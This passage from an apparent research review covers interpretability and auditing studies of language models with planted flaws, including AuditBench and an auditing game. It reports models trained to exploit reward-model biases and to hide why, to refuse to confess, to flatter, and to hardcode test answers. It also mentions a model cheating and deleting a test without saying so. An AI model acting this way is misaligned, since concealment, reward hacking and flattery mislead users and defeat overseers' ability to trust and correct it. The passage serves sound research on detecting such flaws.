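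This made the models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It also made Qwen and Llama better at predicting ordinary text, but not Gemma, where replacing activations along any direction tended to do damage.

This edit resembles an internal repair made under nearly ideal conditions. The constant representation of cakes was useful only on the fine-tuning data, so removing it did no harm elsewhere. A direction that formed during ordinary training is more likely to have other uses. Buchan, for example, could not subtract the agreement direction without making his model deny established facts.

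Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. Even one web passage for every ten fine-tuning documents made a considerable difference, and with equal amounts of each, the investigator did no better on average than naming the broad topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs, so it removed part of the flaw as well as the trace.

### The same quirk, planted seven ways

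A fair comparison between training methods needs flaws of equal strength. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They adjusted the training until nearly all models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when a prompt called for it.

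The team used seven training methods. Six added the quirk to a fully trained model using example conversations, documents describing the quirk, or preference training with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, more realistic method built the quirk into the post-training of OLMo 2 1B. That model's developers have published all their training data, so the team could edit some of the original preference data and rerun the preference-training stage.

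The researchers then tried to find the quirks with four interpretability methods:

- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations;
- steering with the average activation difference, much as Minder and colleagues had done;
- the logit lens;
- the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers represent information.

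For all three quirks, building the quirk into normal post-training was among the training methods that made it hardest to find with oracles and steering. The one clear exception was the preference for Italian food when tested with the logit lens. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied by quirk and between OLMo and Gemma.

Quirks were even harder to find when a model had learned them from another model. The team made 96 "students" by distillation, training a clean model on the answers of a model with the quirk. The table shows how often an investigator identified the quirk from an activation oracle's answers.

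| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, built into normal post-training | 10.8% |
| Distilled from a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from a model given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Distilled from a model with the quirk built in | 4.8% |

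Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks added afterwards are easy to find partly because the training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model learns from replies in its teacher's ordinary style, so it doesn't pick up the unnatural one. This matters because real models can also pick up flaws from other models' answers, as in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment.

Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing in unrelated data differ from those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally strong, whereas Minder and colleagues let it weaken as they added data. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the false beliefs in two of Minder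 and colleagues' three models weakened much less than the trace did.

All these models have about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception. The team also changed only one stage of post-training. They expect flaws from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this.

They also did not try to remove the quirks. A repair needs a direction that controls the flaw, and comparing two models is only one way to find it. OpenAI's search for persona features began by ranking differences between models, so it would work less well if those differences no longer reflected the flaw. Contrastive activation addition needs only examples of the behaviour, so it should be less affected. The steering results come closest to evidence about repair. In models with a built-in quirk, adding the average activation difference did little to reveal the quirk,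 so subtracting it would probably do little to remove the quirk.

### Auditing games

Researchers also test their tools by asking people or AI agents to find a flaw that someone else has hidden in a model. In 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* described an early test of this kind. The company trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One bias was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also exploited the other five, and it learned never to reveal why it behaved this way.

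Three of four teams identified the planted flaw. The fastest did it with one researcher in 90 minutes, using SAE features to find the training documents that revealed the flaw. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

Anthropic was at first astonished by the SAE's success, but then found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well. The SAE did better on a harder version of the problem. Searching the data with an omelette recipe that had chocolate in it only turned up more recipes, but some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were related to reward-model biases. Switching those features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate.

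The way Anthropic planted the flaw made the game easier. Given an empty prompt, the model wrote about reward-model biases 2.4% of the time. One researcher called this purely an artefact of the training and said the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of pre-training.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and hardcoding the answers to impossible programming tests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it.

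The team also trained the models not to confess. Before that, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. KTO, the stronger of two methods, penalises confessions directly. It cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The most useful additions were tools that didn't look inside the model. In each of them, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for an unusual way of sampling text:

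- continuing raw text with no chat format (58.0%);
- writing the user's next message (53.2%);
- continuing a reply whose opening words the investigator had chosen (51.6%).

Internal tools helped mainly on the easiest models. The table shows the average change in the investigator's success rate with each of five of these tools, including SAEs, activation oracles and steering.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
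|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation of evasive replies | +6.7 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation of evasive replies | About 1 point |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Tools can make an investigator worse by sending it after false leads. For instance, steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misbehaviour it didn't have. The investigator could also fail to use good evidence. On the model that hardcoded test answers, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning may have made all their models easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

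A later paper, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), supports that worry. It examined smaller versions of the document-trained AuditBench models. The fictional AI system or company from their training documents appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 completions. In a sample of these mentions, 41% were unrelated to the prompt. Most of the model organisms in the study had also become less consistent in their preferences and worse at following instructions.

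Some of this evidence is disputed. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the main results came from the Llama models, and that the smaller models had an unusual chat format that probably explained their broken reasoning. Another critic pointed out that a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow precise instructions less well, but he agreed that the planted quirks were too prominent for testing auditors. In the same discussion, independent researchers reported an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench. Their tool generates many completions and selects those to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. It exploits this kind of leakage, which a naturally flawed model might not have.

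### Making planted flaws more natural

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose checking model organisms for more than the planted behaviour. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who studied persona features at OpenAI.) An organism should show the behaviour only when the right trigger is present, keep the original model's abilities, reason in a style that a judge can't tell from the original's, and have high activation naturalness.

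They compute activation naturalness by repeating Minder and colleagues' procedure and decoding 20 tokens at each of the first five positions. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{decoded tokens that relate to the planted flaw}}{\text{all decoded tokens}},$$

so 1 means that the differences do not give the flaw away. Some of the cake-baking models from the *Lottery* study scored about 0.75 to 0.78, which means that nearly a quarter of the tokens related to the quirk.

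The team then planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B that a medical model might pick up. One version diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, another recommended aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. Activation naturalness was at least 0.989 without mixing in any unrelated data, so narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave the obvious trace that Minder and colleagues found. These models had also trained on matching cases without the trigger, where the unbiased answer was correct. That may have prevented them from representing the bias all the time, but the team didn't test this explanation.

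Mixing in chat data had no trace to remove here, and it made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. After training on one chat dataset full of formatted text, for example, 11.1% of the models' reasoning used bullet lists, up from 1.5%. The researchers therefore advise against mixing in such data by default. They recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the weights part of the way back to the original model:

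$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{biased}}$$

In one model with the age bias, the bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, and it fell below the required level only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. As $q$ decreased, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

More natural model organisms aren't always harder to interpret. When Wang, Bau and Wallace reanalysed 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Results for the clinical models were mixed. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat quality. Damage from crude fine-tuning may therefore hide a flaw in some models and expose it in others. These are only correlations, and the researchers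 warn that people could optimise for such scores without making their models more realistic.

### The case for planted flaws

Planted flaws are useful mainly because researchers already know what they planted, so a tool's failure to find the flaw counts against the tool. By contrast, when Anthropic looked for the features behind Mythos Preview's increased cheating and found no clear pattern, it couldn't tell whether its tools had missed a mechanism or there was no single mechanism to find.

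Planted flaws also allow controlled comparisons. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same quirk in seven ways and matched its strength, which let them show that the training method matters. Nobody can rerun a frontier model's training seven times to make the same comparison for a natural flaw. Most of the evidence that planted flaws are unrealistic also comes from experiments with planted flaws.

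Arcadia Alignment points out that extreme model organisms can be useful for testing repairs, since a repair that works on a near-worst-case flaw should also work on milder ones. But this holds only if the extreme flaw is harder to repair. A flaw that dominates the model's activations may have severe effects and still be the easiest to locate and subtract.

Narrow training also happens in practice. Cloud and Slocum note that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on narrow data and deploy the results, and that developers' own post-training is much narrower than pre-training. One reader of their post argued that every common training method except pre-training on web text is narrow, and that frontier models show the same odd fixations and fragility. If so, a model that learns to cheat during long training on programming tasks might have a clearer internal trace than the contrast between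 narrow and ordinary training suggests.

### When a natural flaw is easier

AuditBench deliberately trained its models to keep quiet about their planted flaws, but most natural sycophancy is in plain view. Its AI investigator could reliably identify flattery just by chatting with the models, because they flattered users in ordinary replies. By chatting, it found the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64 runs, but it found the habit in 41 when it could read summaries of longer conversations that another AI agent had held with the model. Neither approach required access to activations.

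A visible flaw also gives developers many examples from which to build a contrastive direction. Meek and colleagues, for instance, could compute theirs from transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B cheating. A developer who already knows about a flaw doesn't have to search for it, and most experiments on planted flaws measure that search.

The developer of a production model also has its training data, which was decisive in Anthropic's auditing game and helped explain some of Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviour. If the developer searches the data and finds examples that rewarded the behaviour, it can remove them and may not need to repair the model's internals.

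These advantages disappear when a flaw is rare or the model's writing conceals it, as when Mythos Preview deleted a test without mentioning it. A developer who doesn't know about such a flaw has no transcripts to compute a direction from and no phrases to search for in the training data.
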